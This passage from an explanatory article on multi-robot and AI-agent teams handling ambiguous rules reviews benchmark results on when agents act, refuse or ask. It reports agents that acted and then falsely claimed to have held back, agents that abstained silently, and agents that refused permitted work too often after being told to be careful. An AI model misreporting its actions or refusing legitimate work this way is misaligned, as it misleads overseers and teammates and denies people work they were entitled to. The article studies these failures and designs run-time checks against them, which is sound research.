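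Part of the reason may be that some people don't teach the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the teaching group. But in simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by only about ten percentage points, which would still have left it ahead. So people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

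A model that predicts people better won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan give an example where one model predicts a set of nine observations four times as well as another, yet gives the true objectives a lower probability, 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper's formula for the second figure has a wrong exponent that would reverse the result, but the paper's tables give 0.148.) Similarly, a model of how people word rules could become very good at predicting phrases that everybody uses and still be no better at identifying which people want distance.

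These results are weaker evidence against inferring intent from sentences than they might seem. The experiment involved paths in a grid, and people may choose words more predictably than they choose paths. The literal robot also infers what the person wants, but it assumes less about why they acted as they did. Its success therefore doesn't support treating a stated rule as the definition of what the rule-giver wants.

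A designer who distrusts the model of the speaker can lower β. In the test-floor example, halving β raises the probability of the stricter reading from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots simpler so that people can teach them more easily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be crucial.

### Whether agents notice that they should hold back

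An agent can ask or refrain only if it notices that something is wrong. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks for language-model agents that use software tools. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single respect that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

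The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent. On average, models succeeded on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1 per cent of those they shouldn't have. Liu and colleagues found that models that were better at completing tasks were little or no better at stopping when they should, though newer models may do better.

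One of the test's eight kinds of problem is an ambiguous instruction, such as "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. The models averaged about 39 per cent on these pairs, and the highest score was 53.3 per cent.

In one run the researchers examined, the instruction was to "finalize" something, which could mean saving it or sending it, and Claude Opus 4.7 saved it. In another, GPT-4o took "reconcile" to mean writing a report, when it could also have meant making purchases. Both models chose the safer meaning without mentioning the other, which Liu and colleagues call "safety-by-luck". Annotators picked these runs as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

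The same thing could easily happen in tests of a team. A robot that habitually reads "clear the bay" as moving boxes aside, rather than throwing them away, looks careful. But nothing will stop it from causing harm if its habitual reading of the next instruction is the harmful one. A tester should therefore include ambiguous rules whose usual reading is dangerous, and record both what the agents do and whether they mention the ambiguity.

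Teammates also need to know when an agent has held back. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where agents should have held back, they took no harmful action but didn't say that they were refusing or needed an answer. A person may notice that nothing has happened, but another robot may already be relying on the job being done. In 2.6 per cent of these runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, which would mislead teammates about what had happened.

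Telling agents to be more careful helped some models and hurt others. This is what happened when the instructions told them never to guess missing details and to ask instead:

| Model | Pairs passed, before and after | Held back wrongly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1 and 62.9 per cent | 5.4 and 11.5 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 and 58.2 per cent | 7.6 and 9.5 per cent |
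| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 and 51.2 per cent | 18.8 and 40.7 per cent |

The test covers single agents, but excessive caution would do more harm in a group. Suppose three robots have to lift a load together, and each wrongly holds back as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, independently of the others. All three would lift 54 per cent of the time without the extra instruction and 21 per cent of the time with it.

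### When to ask

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agents do. Suppose the route past the blue circle earns 12 per journey and the detour earns 10, and that each unit of cost cancels one unit of reward. Robots that go by the average take the close route, which is worth 12 − 1.5 = 10.5. Robots that ask first take the close route if the rule forbids only contact and the detour otherwise, which is worth

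0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 = 11.4

The answer is therefore worth 0.9 units of reward per journey. If interrupting the rule-giver loses 30 units, the answer makes up for that loss after 34 journeys, which ten robots complete within four rounds. So a group that will follow a rule for a long time has more reason to ask than a single agent with one task. At the merge, the answer would come too late for the van and the car but would help every later pair.

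Research on coding agents has reached similar principles. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, and its method looks for questions whose answers would change the agent's behaviour. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that the user must be able to answer the questions. Its trained model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often brought no improvement or made the results worse. A rule-giver can probably say whether a robot may pass half a metre from a circle, but may not know what similarity threshold the cost model should use.

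The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of whether it asks well. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its agent asked questions about 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. It also reports that the agent was right about whether to ask 83.95 per cent of the time when complete instructions were included. Methods that asked about equally often differed substantially in how often they were right. *LHAW* (2026) separately flags questions that repeat earlier ones, questions that the task description already answers, and long series of questions that bring little improvement. For a group, the tester should look for repeats across the whole team, because five robots that each ask the same question once would look efficient individually but make the rule-giver answer it five times.

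*AM-Bench* (2026) counts an agent as having asked for clarification if it asks a question, even if it then carries on without an answer. An agent that only stops does not count. This is a sensible definition of asking, but a test of a safety rule should also check that the agent waited for an answer.

Robots also have to judge their own uncertainty. A common technique, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to choose a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency. The robot can then ask whenever the set contains more than one answer. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) found that a model prompted directly for probabilities was far too confident. Conformal prediction compensated with very large sets, so the robot asked too often. It asked less often when the model first considered what the user might have meant by an instruction such as "Put the block in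 my dominant-hand side hole".

The technique doesn't catch every mistake. In *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025), a system received 60 ambiguous requests, resolved 35 correctly, failed on 9 and flagged 16 as uncertain. It therefore failed on about one in five of the requests it didn't flag, a high rate for an operating theatre.

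### Run-time checks and what a proof covers

A run-time check is a program that inspects each action just before it happens and can block it. If the check doesn't rely on the learned cost used in training, it can stop a harmful action even when training has taught the agents to exploit a violation that the cost missed. It can also stop an action that agents would otherwise take before noticing a problem. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and a check on the cancellation would have run early enough to prevent it.

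Liu and colleagues describe a system by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that blocks an action if the instruction is incomplete, a fact needs verifying or the agent lacks authority, and passes the case on for clarification, verification or handover. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew on 55 studies to list 36 kinds of agent failure, with a prepared response for each. They separate unclear goals from unclear references. The goal is unclear when a music student says "this is too slow", which may mean the playback or the pace of the lessons, while "click this button" has a clear goal but may fit several buttons. They also found that existing systems rarely plan what to do when the first response fails. A team therefore needs to know who decides if the rule-giver doesn't reply.

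A mathematical proof can show that agents follow one reading of a rule, but choosing that reading requires evidence from people. A designer might prove that a controller never lets a robot touch a blue circle, assuming that its sensors and brakes work as described. The proof doesn't establish whether the robot may pass ten centimetres away. If the probability that the rule forbids only contact was 0.7 before the proof, it is still 0.7 afterwards, and there is still a 30 per cent chance that the robots break the intended constraint every time they use the close route. Similarly, a proof that cars satisfy "G(not left → overtaking)" covers only the programmed definition of "overtaking".

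A designer who can't settle the choice can program several readings and run them side by side:

| Verdicts on the planned action | Time to ask | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| All readings permit it | Either | Lets it go ahead |
| All readings forbid it | Either | Blocks it |
| The readings differ | Yes | Holds it and sends the rule-giver one question for the whole team |
| The readings differ | No | Applies a default agreed in advance and saves the case for the rule-giver |

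For joint constraints, the check must cover the planned actions of the whole team, because checking each robot separately could let three into the corridor at once. The default must also assign different actions to different agents. "Wait if in doubt" would leave both the van and the car standing at the merge. "The vehicle in the left lane goes first" gets both through, though sometimes in the wrong order.
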